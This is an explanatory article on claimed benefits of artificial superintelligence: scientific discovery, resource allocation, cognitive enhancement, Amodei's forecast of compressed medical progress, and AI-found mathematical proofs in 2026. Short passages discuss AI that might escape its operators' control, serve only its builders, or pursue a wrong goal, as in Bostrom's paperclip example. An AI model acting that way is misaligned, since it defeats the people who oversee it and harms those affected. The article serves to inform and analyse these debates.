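# Claimed benefits of artificial superintelligence: scientific discovery, resource allocation and human cognitive enhancement

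## What is claimed for superintelligence, and the argument behind the claims

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would outperform the most capable people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, though several companies are trying. Supporters argue for building it largely on the grounds that it could cure diseases, limit climate change, make space more accessible, allocate resources better and make people more intelligent. Many people who fear the technology agree that it could do these things but doubt that anyone could control it.

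The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on or whether it has experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not single intellects. Bostrom notes, for example, that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. This exclusion matters when estimating benefits, because the fair comparison for a superintelligence is all of organised research, including its instruments and the AI it already uses. A system could outperform every individual scientist by a wide margin but improve on organised research by less.

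Superintelligence is often discussed alongside two weaker kinds of AI, narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. Examples are Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AGI matches people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ in how strict they are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognition, including original thought. His test is to give a system only the science known before 1901 and see whether it reaches the results of Einstein's 1905 papers without hints (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*).

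Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, sets a stricter standard in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), where he asks for systems that reliably act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure is the social media feed, which keeps users scrolling by exploiting their short-term preferences.

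### Three families of claims

The idea that one invention could produce all the later ones goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, making the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this condition in full in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but the version of the quotation in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving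 John Good's* stops just before it.

Good's dates were badly wrong. He thought the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century, and three years earlier he had guessed 1978. But his reasoning does not depend on the dates, and later writers have kept it while changing the dates.

Most of the benefits people now promise concern scientific discovery. Hassabis has described DeepMind's plan since its founding as two steps, to solve intelligence and then to "solve everything else". In October 2026 he said that he expected AGI within two to three years and that it could transform scientific research first, particularly physics (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026). He had earlier gone further, claiming that AI could let us begin to colonize the galaxy in 2030 (Wilkins, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, 2025). Altman's list from September 2024,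 reprinted in Fortune (2024), includes "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all of physics". Hassabis expects these benefits from AGI, while Altman, in 2025, promised much the same ones from superintelligence, so it is often unclear how capable a system would have to be to deliver them.

A second group of claims is about allocation, meaning who gets what and which policies a society chooses. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be better than people at working out which policies lead to which results and which means best serve a given aim, and he listed poverty among the things it could eliminate. Good had made a similar claim earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He expected machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions", and thought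 these would be needed because the machines would themselves cause unemployment and, by ending disease, overpopulation. He joked that people would listen provided that the suggestions were sensible and came in sufficiently impressive boxes. The joke touches on a real difficulty, since even a good plan has no effect until someone with the power to carry it out agrees to do so.

Another claimed benefit is the enhancement of people's own minds. Altman wrote in June 2025 that the world might go from a major advance in materials science one year to high-bandwidth brain–computer interfaces the next. These interfaces carry signals between a brain and a machine, and he expected at least some people to "plug in". Bostrom's 2003 paper includes opportunities for people to "vastly increase" their intellectual and emotional capabilities. It also includes a more radical form of enhancement, in which a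 person's brain is scanned and continues as software.

### The argument the claims share

Proponents rarely write the reasoning out in full. Reconstructed for any one problem, it needs four premises:

1. The problem persists because people have applied too little intelligence to it.
2. A superintelligence would supply much more.
3. It would direct that intelligence at the problem, and towards the outcome people want.
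4. Nothing less than a superintelligence would do as well.

If all four hold, building a superintelligence is the best way to solve the problem. Each can fail separately, with different consequences. If the first fails, a superintelligence may be of little use, however intelligent it is. If only the fourth fails, the benefit is real but isn't a reason to build anything so powerful.

Altman comes closest to stating the first premise. He writes that intelligence and energy have long been "the fundamental limiters on human progress", and that with plenty of both people could in theory have anything else. He adds "and good governance" in brackets, but this condition is important, because poor governance may be the main obstacle to solving some of the problems on the list. If a government blocks food aid to a region it is fighting, for example, people go hungry because of that decision rather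 than a shortage of intelligence.

An editor of the volume that carried Good's 1962 essay raised an early doubt about the same premise, appending a note that some scientific problems might resist even a very high-quality artificial intelligence for a very long time. The editor's example was psychical research, which had made no decisive progress despite decades of work by able scientists. The example seems odd now, but it still shows that if there is no effect to find, more intelligence will not find one, and a superintelligence could at best settle the question sooner.

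The second premise is less safe than its wording makes it look, because "more intelligence" can mean either better thinking or a larger amount of it. Good's chain of self-designing machines is supposed to produce better thinking. Copying would produce more of it. Bostrom points out that once one artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, bases his forecast of medical progress on millions of such copies. Copies help most when a task can be split into parts and done in parallel, and much less when each step depends on the result of the last.

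Good recognized the importance of the third premise early. In a 1959 report, which Stafforini excerpts, he wrote that handing the problems of science to machines could end in utopia or in extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Bostrom describes two ways this could fail. The builders might make a system that serves only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might give it the wrong goal, as in his well-known example of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The first failure could count as a success on the narrow definition of alignment, since the system does exactly what its developers intend. Conitzer, a computer scientist, adds that even if the system were willing to obey, people may be unable to give sensible instructions to something far more intelligent than they are.

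Much of the disagreement between enthusiasts and pessimists is only about this third premise. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three camps. Two of them largely agree on how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its operators could keep control. The remaining camp expects AI to speed up science and the economy without radically changing civilisation, for better or worse.

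The fourth premise gets the least defence. Bostrom writes that it is "hard to think of any problem" a superintelligence could not solve or at least help to solve. Even if that is right, a lesser system might help nearly as much. Good allowed that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, and thought that even then machines with a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory would "almost certainly transform both scientific research and trading methods". David Wood, a futurist who wants governments to agree not to build superintelligence, contradicts the fourth premise in his proposal on dw2blog. He says that passive AI systems held below that level can deliver the major economic and humanitarian benefits.

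Neither side can settle in general whether weaker AI could provide these benefits as well. AlphaFold, a narrow system, shows that some of the benefit doesn't require anything like a superintelligence, but one success with proteins does not show that the rest will come as easily. Weaker AI might also take longer. If it would find a given cure twenty years later than a superintelligence, the delay would harm everyone who died of the disease in between. Bostrom put this harm at the centre of a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence.

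### Intelligence is not one scale

All four premises treat intelligence as a quantity that machines can supply when a problem needs more of it. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a chapter in Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann's collection *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, disputes this view. The argument in the pre-review draft starts with animals. Caterpillars, bats and chimpanzees have very different abilities, each good enough for the life the animal leads, and it makes little sense to rank them on a single scale. Extra ability can even be a burden if it uses more energy or brings in more information than the animal can sort through. So for any promised superintelligence, the question is which abilities it would have and whether they are the ones the problem requires.

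The chapter then presents a dilemma. A system with the highest possible ability in every dimension might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to help with a problem like climate change. A more limited system is more likely to exist, but it may lack the ability the problem requires. According to the chapter, proponents say very little about how superhuman wisdom or creativity would produce a solution.

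This objection weakens Bostrom's definition less than it may seem to. He requires superiority in practically every field, which is possible even if there are many fields and no single scale. He doesn't require the maximum in any of them, so the first half of the dilemma applies to a stronger machine than the one he defines. The complaint about missing mechanisms is harder to answer. A machine could be better than people at everything they do and still be unable to solve a particular problem they have failed to solve, so the claim that it could needs a separate argument for each problem. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a related criticism earlier in *Review of SuperIntelligence*, his response to Bostrom's 2014 book, where he describes the machine that Bostrom expects as "almost omnipotent". The Stellenbosch chapter takes up Davis's point that people slide from great intelligence to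 something like omnipotence.

Some of the chapter's claims about the limits of AI are out of date. It says there is no good reason to expect fluency in language to carry over into scientific creativity, and that current systems excel only at a limited range of specific tasks. But in 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the long-open Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Even the mocking *Sam Altman Crows That AI Is Now Smarter* (Landymore, 2026) grants that the company's old boast of "PhD-level" ability came true, "sort of". The result also counts against the argument in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) that a model's dependence on its training data is a significant barrier to expanding knowledge itself. It does not bear on Erden's other main objection, that neural networks overwrite old knowledge when they train on something new, because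 that objection is about how systems learn.

A proof also does not address the chapter's best point, which is about coordination. Poverty and climate change persist partly because solving them would require many parties, each acting on short-term self-interest, to change their behavior. A solution has to work, be morally acceptable to those it affects, and arrive within a limited time and budget. Such a solution may not exist, and if it does, people would still have to carry it out once it was found.

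As of December 2026, AI systems settle open problems in mathematics, and Altman says that AI is now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists. But these systems fall short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In a talk at MIT on 3 December, Hassabis said that even AGI was perhaps a few years away, because current systems still make mistakes on basic questions and cannot come up with a conjecture as deep as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers (虎嗅网, *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈*, 2026).

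In the same talk, Hassabis suggested that progress should come first in fields such as mathematics, where answers can be checked. It should come later in the physical sciences, which still need experiments, and in drug development, which is short of data and requires slow clinical trials. The list can be extended beyond science. Cutting emissions and settling space take money and construction as well as ideas, economic plans and aid programmes need the agreement of people who may lose by them, and a brain implant needs a patient who consents to surgery. Taking the claims roughly in this order, from pure thought to social agreement, makes the first premise easier to test, because the later cases depend more on things other than intelligence.

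## The forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would let biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of ordinary progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". Amodei worked in biology and neuroscience before he became head of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. His forecast is one of the most detailed attempts to put numbers on the hope that AI will cure diseases. He calls his predictions guesses and expects many details to be wrong, but he gives his reasons step by step, so readers can check them.

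### Powerful AI and the returns to intelligence

Amodei counts the 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, such as ordering materials or directing an experiment, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment remotely. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, repeats the definition word for word.

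Powerful AI is close to Bostrom's superintelligence, but it only has to be better than the best people, not far better. Most of its advantage comes from running many copies at high speed. The forecast is therefore mainly about what a much larger amount of expert thinking would do for medicine.

Amodei finds it implausible that a superior intelligence would solve everything within days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He finds it equally implausible that extra intelligence would add almost nothing because data and social obstacles already limit the pace of progress. He can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

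To find the answer in between, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. Amodei proposes asking similarly how much more intelligence helps with a given task, and how soon. Where the returns to intelligence are low, something else is the limiting factor, and he lists five candidates.

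One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot shorten. Data can also be scarce. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

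Intrinsic complexity limits what anyone can predict. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects under each other's gravity, where small errors grow exponentially. If the error in such a forecast doubled every day, measuring the starting positions a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

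Human constraints include the legal requirements for clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work technically. The last factor is physical law, which prevents anything from travelling faster than light and sets a minimum amount of energy needed to erase a bit of information.

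In his view, only physical laws are absolute limits. Given time, intelligence can find ways around much of what else slows progress, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces an experiment on live animals, or by helping to improve the trial system. So the returns to intelligence in a field could be low at first and much higher a few years later.

### From one discovery a year to ten

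Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up starts from his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year, and that these few discoveries drive more than half of the progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take out a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a disease.

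He then argues that a shortage of talent limits how often such discoveries happen. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on a long random search. Many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects were also often small and poorly funded, which suggests to him that ingenuity mattered more than money.

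Finally, he thinks most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once. Powerful AI would supply the researchers and raise the rate from about one major discovery a year to ten. Five to ten years at that rate would produce 50 to 100 major discoveries, which would otherwise take biologists 50 to 100 years. He says everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from them".

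The argument depends heavily on that last claim. Suppose that major discoveries drive half of all progress, and that the other half comes from follow-up work, which includes testing treatments on patients and continues at its old pace. Ten times as many discoveries would then make total progress 5.5 times faster (0.5 × 10 + 0.5), and a decade would bring 55 years of progress. Reaching 100 would require the follow-up work to go ten times faster too.

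The evidence about talent also has other possible explanations. A scientist who has made one great discovery attracts money and good colleagues, which make the next one easier. Part of CRISPR's 25-year delay may have come from waiting for other tools, such as cheap genome sequencing. For every small project that succeeded, many equally ingenious ones may have failed and been forgotten, so the successes alone don't show how much ingenuity matters. Amodei's view may still be right, but his examples support it only weakly.

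He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year but is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10, even though both imply a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. Some experiments must be done in sequence, and animal studies and new instruments rarely work the first time, so a chain of them may not fit into one year. It could fit into ten, and AI could run a great many chains in parallel.

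### What he expects medicine to achieve

Amodei's main medical predictions for the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives are these:

| Area | Prediction | Exceptions and doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains that resist many drugs |
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases both down by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
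| Genetic disease | Embryo screening prevents most of it, and a successor to CRISPR cures most people who have it | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, once better measurements reveal the cause | Damage that has already happened |
| Heart disease, diabetes, obesity, autoimmune disease | Much better treatment | None given |
| Ageing | A human lifespan of about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the period |

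He also expects people to gain control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, and he makes similar forecasts for mental illness. He adds that wiping out infections everywhere depends on reducing poverty as well as on medicine.

He supports the cancer prediction by noting that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, so he considers most cancer on track to disappear this century even without AI. But at 2% a year, death rates would fall by 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%. His figure therefore requires treatments that lower death rates faster than that. He hopes for drugs that stop a cancer at its earliest stage, and for treatments tailored to each tumour's genome, which are possible today but very expensive.

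The lifespan prediction has weaker support. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 during the 20th century, and Amodei calls another doubling "on trend". He acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, especially in childhood, while the next would require slowing ageing. That seems to me a reason not to extend the trend at all, because a country where almost every child survives can gain little more by preventing childhood deaths. He also cites drugs that raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, well short of doubling it.

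In September 2026 Amodei restated the forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. He had given the same window in 2024, when he said that an aggressive AI timeline would deliver the whole list in 7 to 12 years. On 23 September he said the goal sounded hard to reach but was possible if AI could assist at every stage of biomedical research and development, according to Sina's *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026).

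In a November video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this impossible. Amodei's claim goes further than his 2024 essay, which allowed that some cancers would persist and that existing Alzheimer's damage might be very hard to reverse. He wrote in that essay that he usually said little about AI's benefits, partly because company leaders who talk about them can come off as propagandists.

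### When only part of the work goes faster

Amodei's condition that AI must assist at every stage is important because the stages that stay slow set a minimum for the whole. A simple rule gives the size of the effect. Let *p* be the share of the original time that goes to the part AI speeds up, and let *s* be how many times faster that part becomes. The whole process then becomes *S* times faster:

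*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much a program gains from extra processors. Amodei does not use the formula, but the limiting factors he describes are reasons why *p* may be small.

In round numbers chosen for illustration, a drug that takes 12 years to develop might need 3 years of thinking (choosing a target in the body, designing a molecule and interpreting results) and 9 years of growing cells, testing on animals, treating patients and waiting for regulators. Then *p* is 0.25, and if thinking becomes ten times faster, *S* is 1/(0.75 + 0.025), or about 1.29. The drug would still take 9.3 years, and it would take 9 even if thinking took no time.

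A tenfold speed-up would bring the drug to patients in 1.2 years. No improvement in thinking can achieve that, because 9 of the 12 years are spent waiting. In a letter that Constantin quotes, Anthropic's founders say their work can cut the time needed to write clinical trial reports "from months to minutes". Saving three months this way would shorten a 12-year programme by about 2%.

Amodei has three replies to this problem. One is that AI can do many things in parallel. The formula gives the time one drug takes and does not limit how many drugs researchers develop at once, so a world with millions of AI scientists could start thousands of programmes together. But if each takes 9.3 years, only those that begin in the first eight months will finish within the decade, and they will all start too early to use results from one another's completed trials. That leaves no time for second attempts,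 and Amodei expects most cures to need "a few tries", so his forecast also requires shorter trials.

He thinks they would, because better drugs are easier to test. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to tell whether it does more good than harm. A common statistical rule of thumb supports him. It holds that a trial comparing two groups needs about 16/*d*² patients in each, where *d* is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. A trial therefore needs about 400 patients per group if the benefit is small, with *d* at 0.2, but only about 16 if *d* is 1.

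Regulators also move faster when a treatment clearly works. They approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months would have been reasonable. He concludes that a very effective drug might need only about a year from start to finish. In the example above, cutting the 9 years of waiting to one and the 3 years of thinking to 0.3 gives a total of 1.3 years, and three attempts in a row would take about four. The forecast therefore fits into 5 to 10 years on his assumptions, but most of the 10.7 years saved per attempt come from shorter waiting, and only 2.7 from faster thinking.

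COVID was an unusually favourable case because so many people were catching the disease that a trial could show within months whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. A drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's may need years of follow-up however well it works, because the disease develops over decades. Even a very effective drug needs a large trial to reveal rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in a thousand, a trial must treat about 3,000 people.

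He proposes better models of disease as a way to address slow trials of this kind. If cell tests, animal tests or computer simulations predicted a drug's effects in people more accurately, fewer drugs would fail in trials and researchers would need fewer rounds. He considers this especially important for ageing, where researchers need a measurement that predicts within months how a treatment will affect lifespan, and that stays accurate once they start designing drugs to improve that measurement. Without one, a drug that doubled the human lifespan might exist for decades before anyone could be sure of its effect.

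### The experiments behind the models

The main difficulty with this reply is that building the models takes experiments. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's essay, McCarty argues that many of the obstacles slowing biology today are physical rather than computational. McCarty would like a "virtual cell", a simulation accurate enough to replace much laboratory work, but biologists do not know enough to build one. Even in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions. Researchers also cannot tell whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium without trying it.

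Living things are also hard to predict because they compensate for damage. When scientists deleted the gene for Akt1, an important signalling protein, in mice, about 40% died soon after birth, while the rest survived and looked entirely normal. More reasoning about existing data may not explain such a result if nobody has measured the interactions that cause it.

Getting the missing measurements is slow and expensive. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about 10 cents, but has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters of DNA, so a laboratory pays about $300 to order the gene for it. If an AI designed a million such proteins, ordering the genes alone would cost about $300 million.

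Amodei responds to such objections by saying that people wrongly picture AI as a tool for analysing data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" who plans experiments, tells people and robots which ones to run, and invents new ways to measure things. McCarty doubts that automation will work well soon, because even common experiments often fail for reasons that are hard to find. He quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its projects. A robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish. I think the story supports both sides. The AI would need to be good at observing and handling physical materials, but a smarter investigator might also find such a problem in less than six months.

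McCarty's suggestions for faster experiments give an idea of how large the gains might be. The marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for *E. coli*. Doubling the growth rate of the bacteria that copy DNA could save a day or two. Saving two days on a week-long procedure would make it 1.4 times faster, which would help thousands of laboratories but is far short of a tenfold gain. McCarty expects AI to accelerate biology, and he disagrees with Amodei mainly about the order of events. He thinks researchers must improve experiments and data before AI can be most useful.

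Drug companies raise a similar objection about the later stages. Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* that executives doubt Amodei's timeline because AI cannot bypass drug development, trials and approval. Amodei claims that a very good drug would pass through these stages in about a year, not that AI could bypass them. The executives' objection is strongest for diseases where a year is too short to see whether a drug has worked.

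### Counting research effort instead of discoveries

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar forecast in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They reason from how quickly the total supply of research effort could grow, whereas Amodei counts discoveries and asks what limits them.

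By their estimate, worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If human labour grew by 5% a year, AI labour would grow by 2,500%, or 26-fold, each year. At that rate, if AI did the equivalent of 1% of human research today, it would do about a quarter as much as all human researchers after one year and almost seven times as much after two. The supply of research could therefore change abruptly, even if AI had contributed almost nothing shortly before.

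*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites three trends to explain why AI labour might grow so fast. Developers have multiplied the computing power in the largest training runs by about 4.5 each year since 2010. Better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 3 each year, and techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another factor of 3. Multiplying the three gives about 40, which MacAskill and Moorhouse state cautiously as "more than 30x per year".

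Some of these inputs are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth in computing power between 2022 and 2024 runs from 1.5 to 11.8 times, and the factor for techniques applied after training is an informal estimate by Anthropic. Using 1.5 instead of 4.5 still gives growth of 13.5 times a year, which is far above 5%. The calculation also assumes that the trends continue past the point where AI matches human researchers, and that AI labour can replace human labour. Training a model with 30 times more effective computing power makes it better, but not obviously equivalent to 30 times as many researchers.

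Progress also does not grow in proportion to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Hassabis, expect smaller gains in drug development than in fields where researchers can proceed by reasoning or simulation. So even if they are right about technology as a whole, medicine may well advance more slowly than average. Their paper supports Amodei's claim about how much thinking AI could supply, but not his more doubtful claim that trials and experiments would speed up enough to use it.

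They also worry about how people would make decisions in such a decade. If technology moved ten times faster and people did not, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They give an example from the pandemic, when US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the law requires 15 days' public notice. A month hardly matters in a 12-year programme, but it is a large part of the two months that Amodei would have liked the whole approval to take.

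### Progress beyond human level

Other critics, many of whom expect superintelligence soon, think Amodei is too cautious. He imagines millions of AIs somewhat smarter than the best humans, but seems to leave them at that level for 5 to 10 years. The critics argue that such AIs could design better AIs, better chips and more power plants to run them. They also doubt that physical limits would slow progress for long if AIs applied more thought to them than civilisation has ever applied to any problem. Capable robots might make experiments ten times faster because the work would no longer wait for human hands, and machines that build things atom by atom, if they are possible, might speed it up far more.

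In footnotes, Amodei says that AI will probably help to build more powerful AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because other factors limit what extra intelligence can achieve. He adds that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence. This second point concerns how fast people would want medicine to change and is not evidence that a faster pace is impossible.

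In the optimistic case above, a drug takes 1.3 years, of which only 0.3 is thinking. A superintelligence that thought instantly would save only those 0.3 years, unless it also shortened the remaining year of tests and trials. The critics believe it would, but they would need to explain how for each kind of delay. Robots could speed up lab work, for example, but they can't make a patient's disease develop faster. To avoid that wait, a superintelligence would need models of the human body good enough to replace the trial, and people would have to trust them.

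Events since 2024 partly support the critics. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Systems well beyond his powerful AI could therefore arrive during the years his forecast covers. If he is right about the returns to intelligence, most of the medical benefit would come from AI at about the level he described in 2024, and more advanced systems would add fairly little. If the critics are right, stopping at that level would prevent many of the cures, or at least delay them.

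## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

Of the fields people expect superintelligence to transform, mathematics depends least on anything besides thought. It has almost none of the limiting factors that slow medicine, so any speedup in research from extra intelligence should appear first in mathematics, as it did in 2026.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August. A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came in September, followed by hundreds of further results in October and a resolution of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

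### The local smoothing conjecture

On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It concerns how waves focus. When a thin circular ripple closes in on its centre, all its energy ends up in one small spot and the water shoots up. If the ripple's width is a hundredth of the distance it travels, the spike lasts for about a hundredth of the trip, so someone who looked at a random moment would probably miss it. The conjecture is that waves in general, however sharply they focus, are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at their worst one, as 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

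The precise version is an inequality. Let *g* be the shape of a wave released from rest, *u* the wave at later times, and *n* the number of dimensions of space. Set *p* = 2*n*/(*n* − 1). Then for every ε > 0 there is a constant *C*(ε) such that

‖*u*‖ in *L*ᵖ(ℝⁿ × [1, 2]) ≤ *C*(ε) · ‖*g*‖ in *W*^(ε,*p*)(ℝⁿ)

The left side measures the size of the wave from time 1 to time 2, with an exponent *p* that gives extra weight to high peaks. The right side measures the starting wave and a small amount of its roughness, expressed as ε of a derivative. At a single instant, the same bound can require as much as (*n* − 1)/(2*n*) of a derivative, which is a quarter in two dimensions and a third in three. Averaging over time brings the required amount as close to zero as one likes, which is why the effect is called "smoothing".

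*A sharp square function estimate for the cone in ℝ³* (Guth, Wang and Zhang, 2020) proved the conjecture in two spatial dimensions. OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension. According to 杨, the key was a new auxiliary differential equation.

The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *'Once in a Century' Proof Settles Math's Kakeya Conjecture* (2025) introduces it with the problem of turning a pencil on a desk through every direction while sweeping over as little of the surface as possible. Spinning the pencil about its middle sweeps out a circle, but sliding it as it turns can make the area as small as one likes. The conjecture is that, even so, a set containing a unit segment in every direction must have the full dimension *n* of the space around it. If each segment is thickened to a width δ, the total volume shrinks more slowly than any fixed power of δ.

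The two conjectures are connected because a wave can be broken into thin beams travelling in different directions. If the beams overlapped too heavily, the wave would stay concentrated for too long, so limiting how much waves can focus also limits how much the beams can overlap. Local smoothing also implies Stein's restriction conjecture, about waves whose frequencies lie on a curved surface, and Guth notes that this in turn implies Kakeya. He says the proof of Kakeya in the plane takes only a couple of pages. The three-dimensional case remained open for about fifty years until Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025.

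### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI had a Lean version of the local smoothing proof one day after the original. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, explains that formal proofs break an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one mechanically. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, and the proof fails if any step is invalid.

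Before 2026, translating a proof into this form was slow, expert work. In September, Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. A Lean check that month also confirmed an older proof, announced by Harald Helfgott in 2013, that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The original had problems, and the repaired argument ran to more than 500 pages. The start-up Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no one person had fully understood, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

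Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, so a proof of a subtly different statement would pass. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard therefore proposed four questions for AI-written proofs: is the statement right, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid?

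OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, dated 4 December, shows why the third question matters. The conjecture says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the sphere's smooth structure, so one exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one exception, while the accompanying papers say there are infinitely many.

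### The Riemann hypothesis and the part people played

Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, lie on a single line. This conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, implies a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating that number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

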